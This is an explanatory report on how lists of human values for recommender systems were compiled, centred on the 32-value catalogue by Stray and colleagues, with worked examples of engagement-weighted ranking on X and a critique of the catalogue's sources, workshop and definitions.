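# Lists of human values for recommender systems: how they were compiled, what can be measured, and what is missing

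## What a list of values is for in a recommender system

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the videos that YouTube suggests, the songs in many streaming playlists and the stories in a news app. The first ones date from the mid-1990s. One of these, GroupLens, asked readers of the discussion forum Usenet to rate posts with a single keystroke, then predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix later did much the same with star ratings. But people were hard to persuade to rate every post they read or film they watched, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, so designers turned to what people did anyway, such as which headlines they clicked and what they bought. Recommenders have relied mostly on such behaviour ever since.

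Much of what people value doesn't show in their behaviour, so researchers have drawn up lists of the values that recommenders ought to serve. The largest list, which this report calls the 2022 catalogue, is in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), by a team from universities, civil society groups, the BBC and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify. The journal version of June 2024 names 32 values, from privacy to awe, and gives each an interpretation, an example measure and an example design that might promote it.

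### From a pool of items to a feed

Most large recommenders share a basic design, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. It starts with a pool of items, such as a news organisation's own articles, songs that publishers supply to a music service, or posts by a social network's users. Human and automated moderators remove items that break the platform's rules. The remaining items are eligible for recommendation, and there can be billions of them on a big platform.

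The other steps happen when somebody opens the app. First, candidate generation, a fast and deliberately overbroad filter, cuts the pool to between a few hundred and a few thousand items that might suit this person at this moment. A more elaborate model then scores each candidate to rank them. Finally, many systems re-rank the top items by comparing them with one another. Without this last step, in Partnership on AI's example, a news app might fill all ten of its top slots with stories about Donald Trump because each story scores well on its own.

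X, formerly Twitter, has published its code. Its feed draws candidate posts partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a search across the whole network, according to xAI's *X algorithm*, the company's own description. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a single request through the code, in which the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring, and puts 35 in the feed.

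Scoring is where a platform's priorities enter. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × probability of behaviour 1) + (weight 2 × probability of behaviour 2) + …

X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. A like had a weight of 0.5, so a copied link had 20. A tap on "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 that month, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code. The table applies these three weights to two posts competing for one user's attention, using invented probabilities.

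| Predicted behaviour | Weight, August 2026 | Post A: a friend's holiday photo | Post B: an angry claim about a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| **Score** | | **0.104** | **0.209** |

Post A, the photo, scores 0.15 + 0.04 − 0.086 = 0.104, and Post B, the angry claim, scores 0.025 + 0.40 − 0.216 = 0.209. Post B scores twice as high, even though the user is six times as likely to like the photo and more likely to reject the angry claim. This is because a two per cent chance that somebody will copy the link adds 0.40 to Post B's score.

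By about the start of December, Mick put the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72, with a copied link still at 20. With these weights, the same probabilities for the same user give the photo 0.141 and the angry claim 0.157, which is close to a tie. X's real formula has more terms, and the system adjusts the sum afterwards, but the example shows how much the scores depend on the weights.

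xAI advertises that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and left the heavy lifting to a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. That applies to the predictions. The weights are still constants in a configuration file, and somebody has to pick them.

Many recommenders also add terms that do not predict behaviour. Stray and colleagues mention the credibility of a source, the diversity of a playlist and whether an item tends to inspire people. A platform can use such terms to write a value directly into the formula.

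### Engagement is an imperfect sign of value

The behaviours in the formula are collectively called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour in the normal use of a platform, such as clicks, shares and watch time, that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. This definition requires only a presumed correlation with value, and it excludes evidence from outside normal use, such as survey answers.

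Platforms have reason to rank by engagement because nobody uses a system that produces none. Partnership on AI points out that this holds whether the money comes from advertising, subscriptions or philanthropy, and that engagement dominates recommendation even at the BBC. Jonathan Stray, the catalogue's lead author and no defender of the status quo, said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that engagement ranking helps platforms keep their users over the long term and is "not universally bad for users either".

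Clickbait is the standard example of the correlation between clicks and value failing. Partnership on AI writes that it "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the article was valuable to the reader. Publishers could therefore attract clicks to a disappointing article with its headline, and the recommender would keep promoting it.

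The problem was operationalization, the step that turns an abstract idea into something you can measure repeatedly. An engineer can define "timely" as posted within the last day or week and lose little of its meaning, but defining "valuable to the reader" as "clicked" loses a great deal of it.

Platforms worked for years to reduce clickbait. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe how Yahoo and Facebook began to measure dwell time, which is how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the feed. Facebook also compared clicks with shares, reasoning that people rarely share an article that disappointed them. These hand-designed measures still missed much of what people mean by clickbait. Facebook and Flipboard, a news aggregator, later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled, and these classifiers worked better.

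Clickbait is a fairly easy case because the disappointed reader would agree that the click was a mistake. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), an observational study, examines a harder case by comparing what X users say they care about with what X shows them. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected users on a standard psychological inventory of 19 values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the person chose, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. The researchers' explanation is that people engage more with content they disagree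 with, and the ranking formula counts an angry reply as interest.

The finding is good evidence of a gap between engagement and stated values. Whether the gap harms anyone is less clear. In surveys, people may describe who they would like to be rather than who they are, and a post that conflicts with someone's values can still teach them something. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, does not want feeds that show people only what they agree with. But the result does rule out the idea that ranking by engagement simply gives people what they care about. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that engagement ranking follows no explicit value system but still produces feeds that are not value-neutral.

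### Values, stakeholders and value-sensitive design

The 2022 catalogue defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition taken from earlier work on the design of technology. The definition is deliberately broad. Other researchers had discussed recommenders in terms of fairness, well-being, human rights or the alignment of AI with human intentions. Stray and colleagues treated all of these as ways of talking about values, without trying to reconcile the different vocabularies.

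The earlier work belongs to value-sensitive design, an approach the information scientist Batya Friedman and others developed. Its premise is that designers should deal with values while building a system, rather than wait for complaints. The work is partly conceptual (whose values are at stake, and what do they mean?), partly empirical (what does the system do to people's lives?) and partly technical (which design would serve the value better?). The approach also supplies the term stakeholder, for anyone a design choice affects. A recommender's stakeholders include its users, the people who make the content and the platform. They also include people who have never opened the app, such as the residents of a quiet street where a navigation service has started sending traffic.

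### Why researchers wanted a list

In September 2020 Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and media organisations, gathered 40 researchers, product managers, journalists and others to discuss recommender systems. One of the three topics was what these systems should aim for instead of engagement. About a year later Leibowicz, Moon Sehat and colleagues (2021) returned to this question in *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement, We Have to Know*, arguing that critics of engagement need to say what should replace it.

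Part of the motive was frustration with how platforms fixed problems. The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues reviewed changes that companies had made to real recommenders and repeatedly found the same sequence. Staff notice a problem, such as clickbait, and name it. They build a way to detect it, usually a classifier trained on labelled examples, and then adjust the recommender to show people less of it. The same process can promote something desirable, and Facebook used a version of it in 2017 and 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions".

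The routine works, but each cycle takes months or years and often starts after the problem is widespread. Fixing one problem may also create another. A platform that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time in the app may get less clickbait but more addiction. The routine also depends on what staff happen to notice, which favours problems that affect them and their friends. A list drawn up in advance with people from outside the company is an obvious way to address this bias. It helps less with the other problems, since someone still has to build a detector for every entry.

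The deeper motive for listing values is technical. A ranking system needs an objective, a quantity to maximize, and "do not optimize for engagement" does not name one. If all three weights in the table are set to zero, both posts score zero and the system has no basis for ranking one above the other. Stray and colleagues ask what social media recommenders should optimize for if not engagement, and call the question "more than rhetorical".

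A chronological feed avoids the weighted sum, but it has effects of its own. It favours whatever was posted most recently and lets through spam and other low-quality posts. It makes some sense for X but, as Stray and colleagues observe in the journal version of the catalogue, little for Netflix, Spotify or Amazon. Some policymakers take the view that a platform need not optimize anything, and have turned to chronological feeds or bans on personalization. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) notes these proposals and argues that better alternatives exist.

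Experimental evidence now shows that changing how a feed is ranked can change outcomes people care about. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-order the feeds of desktop users on three platforms for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative algorithms. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization, which is roughly the hostility people feel towards the other political side. However, this is evidence about one outcome, which was chosen and defined beforehand. A list of 32 values provides candidates for a ranking formula but doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

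### Values or harms

In their 2022 preprint, Stray and colleagues argue that a list of harms would be too narrow because it would leave out the chance to do good. Their model is medical ethics, which asks doctors and researchers to do good as well as avoid harm, and to respect autonomy and justice. People had suggested listing harms because stopping a recommender from contributing to depression seems more urgent than making it keep people happy. Stray and colleagues agree that the choice is sometimes only one of wording, since a harm arises when a recommender works against something people value.

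Their other argument is that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without also defining the good. A news recommender should not promote false information, but that rule does not determine which of the many true stories it should show.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because an engineer can build a recommender using only a list of harms. The system can optimize for engagement, remove content that breaks the rules, and lower the score of anything a classifier marks as hateful or false. Large platforms already work roughly like this. But if a news app built this way has two accurate stories, one about a celebrity's divorce and one about a rise in local bus fares, neither gets a penalty for falsehood, and the app orders them by predicted clicks. Listing only harms therefore leaves engagement as the working definition of good without anyone having to defend it.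 This weaker version of the argument holds, and it is enough to justify listing values.

A list of harms still has some advantages. People who disagree about the good life may still agree that a feed should not push endless diet videos at someone with an eating disorder. A company that tries to foster its users' personal growth also claims more say in their lives than one that only promises not to hurt them. The contrast is less sharp in the catalogue, because most of its entries cover both preventing harm and promoting good. For example, a platform can serve mental health by withholding the diet videos or by helping people find support.

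European law mostly addresses harms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess certain risks every year, including illegal content, damage to fundamental rights and manipulation that affects public health or elections, and to mitigate those they find. The journal version of the catalogue drops the preprint's general defence of values, but in it Stray and colleagues object that the Act covers only potential harms and that companies generally mitigate these after they have built the system. They cite a German law that places certain obligations on platforms for the diversity of content. Legislatures can evidently require platforms to promote something good as well as to reduce harm, though a regulator then has to decide how much diversity is enough.

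## How the 2022 catalogue was compiled

Stray and colleagues built the catalogue largely from four existing lists. They added ideas from ethical traditions that they feared a mostly American workshop would neglect, consulted about 40 people through Partnership on AI, and merged the results into the final entries. The 2022 preprint and the 2024 journal version differ on the order of these steps and on what the 40 people did.

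### The four source lists

The team looked for earlier compilations of values, issues and risks for recommenders or for AI in general. They chose four, none of which is specifically about recommender systems.

One source, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), covers what organisations have said publicly about AI. New statements of AI principles were appearing frequently by early 2018. Jessica Fjeld, a Harvard University researcher who was collecting them, told the university's Berkman Klein Center (2020) that the documents shared some vocabulary but that it was hard to tell how similar they were. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* compared 36 prominent documents from companies, governments and coalitions, and sorted their 47 principles into eight themes. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, which worked on the project, lists these as privacy, accountability,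 safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, professional responsibility, human control of technology, and the promotion of human values. Many of the documents touched on all eight, and just under half referred to human rights.

Six of the eight themes reappear in the catalogue under the same name or a similar one. The exceptions are professional responsibility, which is absent, and "promotion of human values", which describes the whole catalogue better than any single entry. The themes are evidence of what organisations will endorse in public. Endorsing a principle is easy for a company or a government, so one could appear in all 36 documents without anybody having acted on it.

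BBC's *Human Values White Paper* (2021) presents 14 values drawn from 18 months of research, which Kerlin (2021), a scientist in the BBC's research department, details in a booklet. The team began with more than 100 hours of desk research, covering over 100 academic papers and more than 50 of the BBC's own data sources. They then studied people aged 16 to 34 through 20 in-depth interviews, five focus groups, seven workshops with a deck of value cards, and surveys with over 500 responses. Participants sorted the cards to show which values mattered most at their current stage of life and at earlier and later ones. Researchers at Salford University helped check the results, and the team held further focus groups and interviews to test the wording, according to BBC's *Human Values Research*.

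The 14 values are:

- achieving goals
- being inspired
- being safe and well
- belonging to a group
- connecting with others
- exploring the world
- expressing myself
- growing myself
- having autonomy
- having impact
- having stability
- pursuing pleasure
- receiving recognition
- understanding myself

Kerlin's team identified the values by thematic analysis, in which researchers group recurring ideas in their material under headings. Kerlin described them to Strickler, in the interview *BBC Senior Research Scientist Lianne Kerlin*, as the values "that the data showed us". But the team also worked from established models of human needs, including the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which includes belonging, esteem and self-actualization. Researchers who know that hierarchy are more likely to find "belonging to a group", "receiving recognition" and "growing myself" in what interviewees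 tell them.

A bigger limitation for the catalogue is that Kerlin wanted to find out what matters to people at a basic level, away from the influence of the media. The study is decent evidence that young people value inspiration or recognition in their lives, but much weaker evidence that they want a news app or video feed to provide them.

The remaining two lists are standards from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. IEEE 7010, published in May 2020, is a guide to assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. According to IEEE (2020), it is based on existing well-being indices and consultation with stakeholders. Partnership on AI counts hundreds of metrics in it. Such metrics exist because economists and governments wanted something broader than economic output. The OECD's Better Life Index, for example, combines crime rates with a survey question about whether people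 feel safe walking alone at night. The overview article *IEEE 7010* (2020) argues for organising AI development around such data.

A collection of metrics is a slightly odd source for a list of values, because anyone using it has to infer the values from what the metrics measure. For example, if statistical agencies ask people whether they feel they belong to their neighbourhood, someone presumably considered belonging important. The advantage, as Partnership on AI points out, is that well-being metrics reflect a consensus that policymakers and researchers have built over decades.

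IEEE 7000, published in 2021, is a procedure for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. The American National Standards Institute credits it with "a clear methodology" in *IEEE Publishes Paper Prioritizing People and Planet* (2023). Stray and colleagues borrowed several of the standard's definitions of values. The definition of control suits a recommender well enough, since it concerns a person's ability to determine settings, events and their consequences. The passage they took for environmental sustainability fits less well, because it starts with respect for the environment and natural habitat but goes on to list maintainability, redundancy and reconfigurability, which one might want in any machine.

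The citations in the catalogue's appendix give a rough idea of where all this material went.

| Source list | What it is based on | Entries in which Stray and colleagues cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 published statements of AI principles | Accessibility, accountability, liberty, privacy, safety |
| BBC values | Interviews, focus groups, card sorting, surveys | Belonging, connection, inspiration, knowledge, personal growth, recognition, self-expression |
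| IEEE 7010 | Existing well-being metrics | None |
| IEEE 7000 | A design procedure that includes definitions of values | Control, environmental sustainability, privacy, transparency |

Stray and colleagues cite at least one of the four lists in 15 entries, about half of those they define. Citations are an imperfect guide to where the entries came from. Fairness, for example, is one of the eight Harvard themes, but its entry cites other works. Still, it is fairly clear that much of the language about personal and social life came from the BBC, and much of the language about rights and the conduct of systems came from the Harvard survey and IEEE 7000. The well-being standard had no visible influence on the entries, perhaps because Stray and colleagues took their example measures directly from the original surveys and psychological scales.

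Some items from the sources are also missing from the catalogue. The BBC's "having stability", which Kerlin explains as a need for certainty and security in life, has no entry of its own. The closest entry, "Safety, Security", is about protection from harm and harassment.

### Additions from other traditions

In the journal version, Stray and colleagues say they expected their workshop to be biased because almost all the participants were in the US. To offset this, they also drew on three bodies of thought. The first was a set of "techno-moral virtues", character traits that the philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks people need to live well with new technology. The second was the feminist ethic of care, which gives weight to relationships and to responsibilities towards particular people. The third was African philosophy that emphasises the bonds between people, including ubuntu, the idea that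 a person is a person through others.

The appendix lists the works that Stray and colleagues name as their sources for all three traditions under a single entry, "Care, Compassion, Empathy". The source for ubuntu is an article on corporate social responsibility in South Africa, published in a business governance journal. The entry "Tradition, History" also briefly mentions Confucian thought, citing a different author. The additions may have influenced discussions and wording in ways that citations don't show, but one entry out of 32 does little to offset a workshop whose participants were almost all based in one country.

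### The Partnership on AI workshop

The team held a workshop because recommenders affect many kinds of people, and a list drawn only from documents might miss what matters to some of them. Partnership on AI invited its roughly 100 member organisations, and about 40 people responded. They discussed the draft list in small groups.

In a survey before the workshop, 29 of the roughly 40 participants identified their sector. Fourteen came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities, so industry made up 28 per cent of those whose sector is known. Even if all of the other eleven or so worked for companies, industry would have had about 19 of the 40 places, slightly under half. These counts are little guide to who spoke most or whose knowledge of the systems most influenced the discussion.

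A more serious gap is between the people the workshop was supposed to represent and the people who came. Stray and colleagues present the workshop as a way to cover the values of many different stakeholders. They count participants by sector and elsewhere describe them as experts, but neither account mentions anyone attending as an ordinary user or a creator. Someone from a digital rights group can speak up for a teenager on TikTok or a musician who depends on playlists, but may not know what either of them would have put on the list.

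The workshop behind the catalogue may well have been the September 2020 workshop on recommender systems, which also had 40 participants and the same host. Stray and colleagues asked their participants for relevant literature, and Partnership on AI similarly compiled a bibliography from references supplied by participants at the September event.

On balance, though, the evidence suggests that the catalogue's workshop was a separate and later event. Stray's blog post about the September workshop mentions a demonstration in which participants filled in a well-being survey, but no draft list of values. Partnership on AI's index of its work, *Content Targeting and Ranking*, dates that post to January 2021. Both versions of the catalogue instead cite a November 2021 post by Leibowicz, Moon Sehat and colleagues. IEEE 7000, one of the four lists behind the draft discussed at the catalogue's workshop,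 was also published in 2021. This evidence is not conclusive, because the team could have used an early draft of the standard and updated the reference later, and neither version of the catalogue gives a date for its workshop. But it would be unwise to use details of the September event to fill gaps in the catalogue's history.

### Two accounts of the same process

The preprint and the journal version both describe the same four source lists and a workshop of about 40 people, but they differ on much of the rest.

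| Step | Preprint, July 2022 | Journal version, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vallor's virtues, ethic of care, African philosophy | The authors added them before consulting anyone | The authors included them in anticipation of a US bias; the timing is unclear |
| Items chosen by hand | The authors added "a few more", to cover known issues such as polarization | No mention |
| Survey before the workshop | About 40 people picked a type of recommender and rated how important each value was for it | 29 people identified themselves; no mention of ratings |
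| Workshop | The same 40 discussed the values in small groups | About 40 people discussed the initial list in small groups |
| Further material | No mention | Workshop transcripts, literature that participants suggested, a short survey afterwards |
| Final step | The authors refined the list and definitions using the feedback | The authors pooled everything into a long list, then merged and edited it over several rounds |

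Most of these differences could be matters of emphasis. A single survey could have asked people both where they worked and how important they found each value, and the preprint's short description may have left out the transcripts. The journal version's appendix keeps the preprint's 31 values in the same order, and the only new name in the main list is entertainment. So the journal version's longer description probably covers work the team had done by July 2022, rather than a second round of consultation.

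Still, the two accounts give the participants different roles. In the preprint, the authors draft a list and the participants help improve it. The journal version describes a more open procedure, in which participants can also add new values to the pool by raising them in discussion, suggesting a reading or answering the later survey.

The order of the steps also affects how much support the additions have. If Vallor's virtues and the other additions were already on the list when it was sent to 40 people, as in the preprint, those people could have objected to them or rated them as unimportant. If they were added later, they rest on the authors' judgement alone. The word "anticipating" in the journal version is consistent with the earlier date but does not prove it.

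The most serious omission is the participants' ratings, the only numbers that would have shown which values they thought important, and for which kinds of recommender. The ratings could have shown, for instance, whether experts thought diversity mattered more for a news app than for a music service. Neither version reports the results, and Stray and colleagues expressly avoid ranking the values in both appendices. The preprint gives one slight hint of the results, where they write that values such as environmental sustainability, meaningful work and tradition did not emerge as particularly relevant to online platforms "in our survey and the literature we reviewed". The corresponding sentence in the journal version refers to the workshop instead of the survey.

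### What it took to get on the list

Those values stayed on the list anyway. According to the journal version, a value made the long list if one person in the workshop or one of the suggested readings mentioned it. It did not have to be practical either. Other entries give an example of a design that could promote the value, but for progress, Stray and colleagues write that they know of none.

A low bar for inclusion makes sense because Stray and colleagues wanted to give discussions in industry, universities and government a reasonably broad set of values to work from. A platform can skip a listed value that few people care about, but a team working from the list may never think of measuring a widely held value that was left out. Because the bar is low, an entry is evidence that somebody informed thought the value relevant, but it is little evidence of how many people hold that value or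 how strongly.

Three of the four source lists draw largely on earlier material, so agreement among the four is not independent confirmation. Fjeld and colleagues compared existing documents, the BBC team interpreted its interviews using existing theories, and IEEE 7010 gathers existing indices. Values such as privacy or belonging may recur partly because the same ideas circulate among people who write such documents.

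Reducing the long list to the final one required much more judgement. Stray and colleagues wanted values more specific than "do good" but more abstract than a particular metric, and they describe finding that level as their main challenge. They put agency, autonomy and efficacy on one line, but kept "Connection" separate from "Community, Belonging". They split the BBC's "being safe and well" across safety, physical health and mental health. These choices are each defensible, but they give no rule for them and publish neither the long list nor a record of what they merged or dropped. Another team could have started from the same material and ended up with 20 values or 50, so the number 32 has no significance of its own.

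The catalogue also draws on its co-authors' own research. Six entries quote the BBC research led by Kerlin, a co-author, and a seventh paraphrases it. Another co-author is Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, and her writing on news recommenders supplies wording for the entries on diversity, knowledge and civic engagement. In "Inspiration, Awe", the definition comes from Kerlin, and the example design is a classifier for inspiring posts that Alon Halevy, the catalogue's second author, helped to develop. People invited to such a project for their expertise will naturally bring their own work, so awe is on the list partly because of who wrote it, and a team with different specialists would probably have produced a somewhat different catalogue.

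### Authors at Meta, Google and Spotify

The journal version has 22 authors. Four list Meta as their employer, two Spotify and one Google, so seven worked for companies whose recommenders the catalogue is about. Nine were at universities. The others worked at the BBC, Partnership on AI, Adobe and Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists. The preprint had 21 authors, six of them at the same three companies. Between the two versions, Parisa Assar moved from Meta to Adobe, and Spandana Singh moved to Meta from the Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank. Chloe Bakalar of Meta, whom the authors had thanked for feedback on the preprint, became a co-author.

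These affiliations could have influenced every step that depended on the authors' judgement: which compilations to use, which items to add by hand, what to merge, and how to define what was left. Because the long list is unpublished, nobody outside the team can check whether any values that were awkward for platforms were dropped. The affiliations could not have changed the contents of the four source lists, which other people had published for other purposes, and they had no bearing on the sectors of those who accepted the workshop invitation.

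The finished entries do not look like the work of people protecting their employers. Under agency, the authors write that a platform should not manipulate users for the benefit of others. Their designs for privacy include controls that limit the use of personal data, and their measure of accountability is an index that an outside organisation uses to grade technology companies. This is only somewhat reassuring, because such statements are easy to accept in general terms. A company can agree that privacy matters and still collect as much data as before. Its interests matter when somebody decides how much engagement to give up for privacy, and the catalogue leaves that decision open.

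Company influence is easier to see in the project's scope. Stray and colleagues ask what the people who build and run large commercial recommenders can do now or in the near future, so they tend to focus on changes that an existing platform could adopt, such as "take a break" notifications and screen-time limits for mental health. A team of, say, child psychologists and competition lawyers might have spent more time on whether some of these products should exist in their present form. Academics who want companies to use their work also have reason to be practical, so this focus could have arisen without anyone at Meta or Google steering the project.

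The company authors also brought inside knowledge of how commercial recommenders operate. Public documentation of this is far scarcer than academic research on recommendation, and the article's description of industry practice draws partly on the authors' experience at several platforms.

### Expert judgement and user research

An obvious criticism of the procedure is that a few dozen experts decided what billions of users value. Stray and colleagues themselves write in the preprint that the values that should matter are those of the people a design affects, and that designers must consider or seek out those people's opinions in some way.

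They answer in the journal version that reviewing literature and consulting experts complements research with users and does not replace it. They point out that the BBC list came from a large study of users, and that their catalogue includes the values found in qualitative studies of people who use recommenders. They also note a good deal of overlap with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They did not aim for a comprehensive list, which they think is probably impossible, and they do not present the catalogue as universal.

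This is a reasonable defence of a first draft. Experts can raise issues that users might not think of in an interview, such as the effect of a recommender on people who never open the app. However, the defence relies heavily on the BBC study, and in the research in Kerlin's booklet, people under 35 talked mostly about their lives in general. The overlap with the UN goals adds little, because those goals cover health, education, work, climate and peace, and almost any broad list of good things would share some of them.

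Among the open problems at the end of the journal version, Stray and colleagues list the lack of an agreed process for involving stakeholders in deciding which values take priority, how to measure them and how to settle trade-offs. They write that they have not supplied such a process, and that the methods they suggest, including juries of users, are still poorly developed for recommender systems.

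## The 32 values and how they are grouped

Stray and colleagues sort the 32 entries in the journal version into six themes. The table lists the entries alphabetically within each theme and separates them with semicolons. Commas within an entry are from the original.

| Theme | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Agency, Autonomy, Efficacy; Control; Usefulness | 3 |
| Well-being | Care, Compassion, Empathy; Community, Belonging; Connection; Entertainment; Inspiration, Awe; Mental Health; Physical Health; Recognition, Acknowledgment; Self-actualization, Personal Growth; Self-expression, Authenticity; Well-being | 11 |
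| Legal and human rights | Accessibility, Inclusiveness; Accountability; Fairness, Equality, Equity; Freedom of Expression; Liberty; Privacy; Transparency and Explainability | 7 |
| Public discourse | Accuracy (Factuality); Civic Engagement; Diversity; Knowledge, Informativeness; Tolerance, Constructive Discourse | 5 |
| Safety | Safety, Security | 1 |
| Societal values | Duty; Environmental Sustainability; Labor; Progress; Tradition, History | 5 |

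The themes are headings for a discussion, not a theory of how the values relate. Stray and colleagues chose them because they "characterize many discussions on these topics", and some values could easily have gone under a different theme. Autonomy is under usefulness and liberty is under rights, although the appendix explains liberty partly as respect for autonomy. Transparency and accountability are under rights because Stray and colleagues use "rights" loosely, for obligations to various parties. In the preprint, they name only five themes. The sixth, societal values, includes entries such as labor and duty, which had hardly come up in their consultation.

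Usefulness, well-being and safety are each both a theme and an entry. This matters most for well-being, because a company that says it has improved its users' well-being could mean either one. The entry refers to a person's own experience, such as how satisfied they are with their life. The theme follows the usage of policymakers, who use well-being as an umbrella term for health, friendship, belonging and much else.

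Entertainment is the only value added in the journal version. Its absence from the preprint is odd, since the list was meant partly for film and music services, which people mostly use for entertainment. The preprint does partly cover the idea in its entry on well-being, which mentions joy and pleasure, "both ephemerally and over the long term". In the journal version, entertainment appears in the main list and in a sentence in the text about short-term emotional experience, but it has no row in the appendix, so it is the only one of the 32 values with no definition, example measure or example design.

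### What the appendix gives for each value

The appendix has 31 numbered rows, each with a value, its interpretation "in the context of recommenders", an example indicator and an example design. An indicator is a measure that someone could offer as evidence that a system serves the value. The three rows paraphrased here show how much the entries differ.

| Value | Interpretation | Example indicator | Example design |
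|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The protection of personal data is fundamental to respect for private and family life. Users should be able to determine whether and how others collect, process and pass on their data. | A data protection impact assessment under the EU's data protection law | Controls that limit data use; federated recommendation algorithms |
| Knowledge, Informativeness | A recommender should keep users up to date on subjects that matter to them, or that could come to matter. Personalised news can inform people better. Curiosity drives people to learn and build skills. | News quizzes; a questionnaire on curiosity | News recommender systems; trending topics |
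| Duty | Duty and obligation contrast with self-interest. | A scale of personal control and responsibility | Ways for users to donate to charity |

The privacy row comes closest to a specification, and an engineer could start work from it. It gives users a fairly definite power over their data, refers to an existing legal procedure, and names federated algorithms as a technique. These train a shared model on users' own devices, so the company receives model updates instead of everyone's raw history. However, the indicator for privacy is a document that the company writes about itself.

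The row on knowledge mixes the aims of telling people more about subjects they already follow, introducing subjects they would follow if they knew of them, and feeding their curiosity. A very curious reader whose feed is full of astronomy might still do badly on a quiz about the week's news. The example design, "news recommender systems", gives little help in choosing between these aims because it covers a whole class of products, including the early ones that promoted clickbait.

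Duty is interpreted in a single sentence, which does not mention recommenders and leaves open whether the platform has a duty to its users or users have a duty to each other. The example design, donating to charity, suggests the latter, but many people would call a donation generous rather than obligatory. Stray and colleagues give the same design for "Community, Belonging". Checking a rumour before passing it on would be a duty more relevant to a feed.

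This difference in detail appears throughout the appendix. In 17 of the 31 rows, the interpretation includes a statement of what a platform or its designers should do, or what users should be able to do. These are the first 15 rows, plus accessibility and accuracy further down. The other 14 only define or describe the value, although some imply an aim. Perhaps the team worked hardest on the top of the table. Anyone who wants to apply the entries on connection, fairness or diversity first has to decide what the platform should do and for whom.

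### Distinctions that are easy to miss

Stray and colleagues use "control" to mean that users can choose what they see and how far the recommender personalizes it, and that they understand how it selects items. Agency concerns the rest of a person's life. Someone who sets every filter in a video app as they like has control over the app, but it does nothing for their agency if they lose the evening they meant to spend on a job application. A careers site without any settings could support their agency without giving them control, by showing them a vacancy they would never have found.

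The appendix blurs this distinction. It gives control and agency the same example design, "recommender controls", with the same three citations. One of its example measures for control is a question about whether "other people usually control my life", which concerns agency. The main text's two examples of agency, help with education and with finding work, reappear in the appendix as designs for personal growth and labor. A designer who worked from the appendix alone could add controls to the feed and think that this addressed both values.

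Having control is also different from feeling in control. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that placebo controls, which do nothing, may make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice the effects of working controls even when those effects are large. Control can also be shared by a community that governs a feed together.

Usefulness resembles what economists call utility, but Stray and colleagues deliberately chose a different word. In economics, utility is a number that represents a person's preferences, with higher numbers for the things they prefer. Economists often infer these preferences from choices. By that method, a man who watches a tenth clip instead of going to bed has shown that the clip had the higher utility for him, even if he says the next morning that the app is a waste of time. His complaint does count in the ordinary sense of "useful", so the appendix proposes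 satisfaction surveys as an indicator.

Its other indicator of usefulness, long-term user retention, is more ambiguous. In the main text, usefulness also includes being useful to creators and to the platform, because nobody would run a recommender that was no use to them. A subscription service depends on retention whether or not its subscribers feel well served, so high retention shows that the system is useful to the company but only suggests that it is useful to anyone else.

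Accuracy requires only that information be true, while Stray and colleagues describe informativeness as getting the right information to the right people at the right time. An accurate report on parking charges in a city 500 miles away is of no use to most readers. Stray and colleagues suggest that a news recommender might deliver a story to readers who have shown interest in the topic, whose lives are affected by the events, or who could help somebody. They say nobody has yet translated such ideas effectively into algorithms.

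The word "accuracy" is also easy to misread. In recommender research, it usually means how well a system predicts what people will click or rate highly. The first definition in the appendix is similar, referring to an AI system's ability to make correct judgements and predictions. The rest of the row is about keeping misinformation away from users. A system could correctly predict that a person will click on a false story, and then show it to them. The word "factuality", added in brackets, makes clear that the value is about whether content is true.

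### Three senses of privacy

Privacy needs more unpacking than any other single word on the list. Stray and colleagues distinguish three senses:

- **What the system knows.** A platform holds data about a user and infers more, for example that the person may have a certain disease.
- **What the platform reveals directly.** The platform may pass information about a user to other users or to outside companies.
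- **What the recommendations give away.** One person's recommendations can allow them to guess what somebody else has been looking at.

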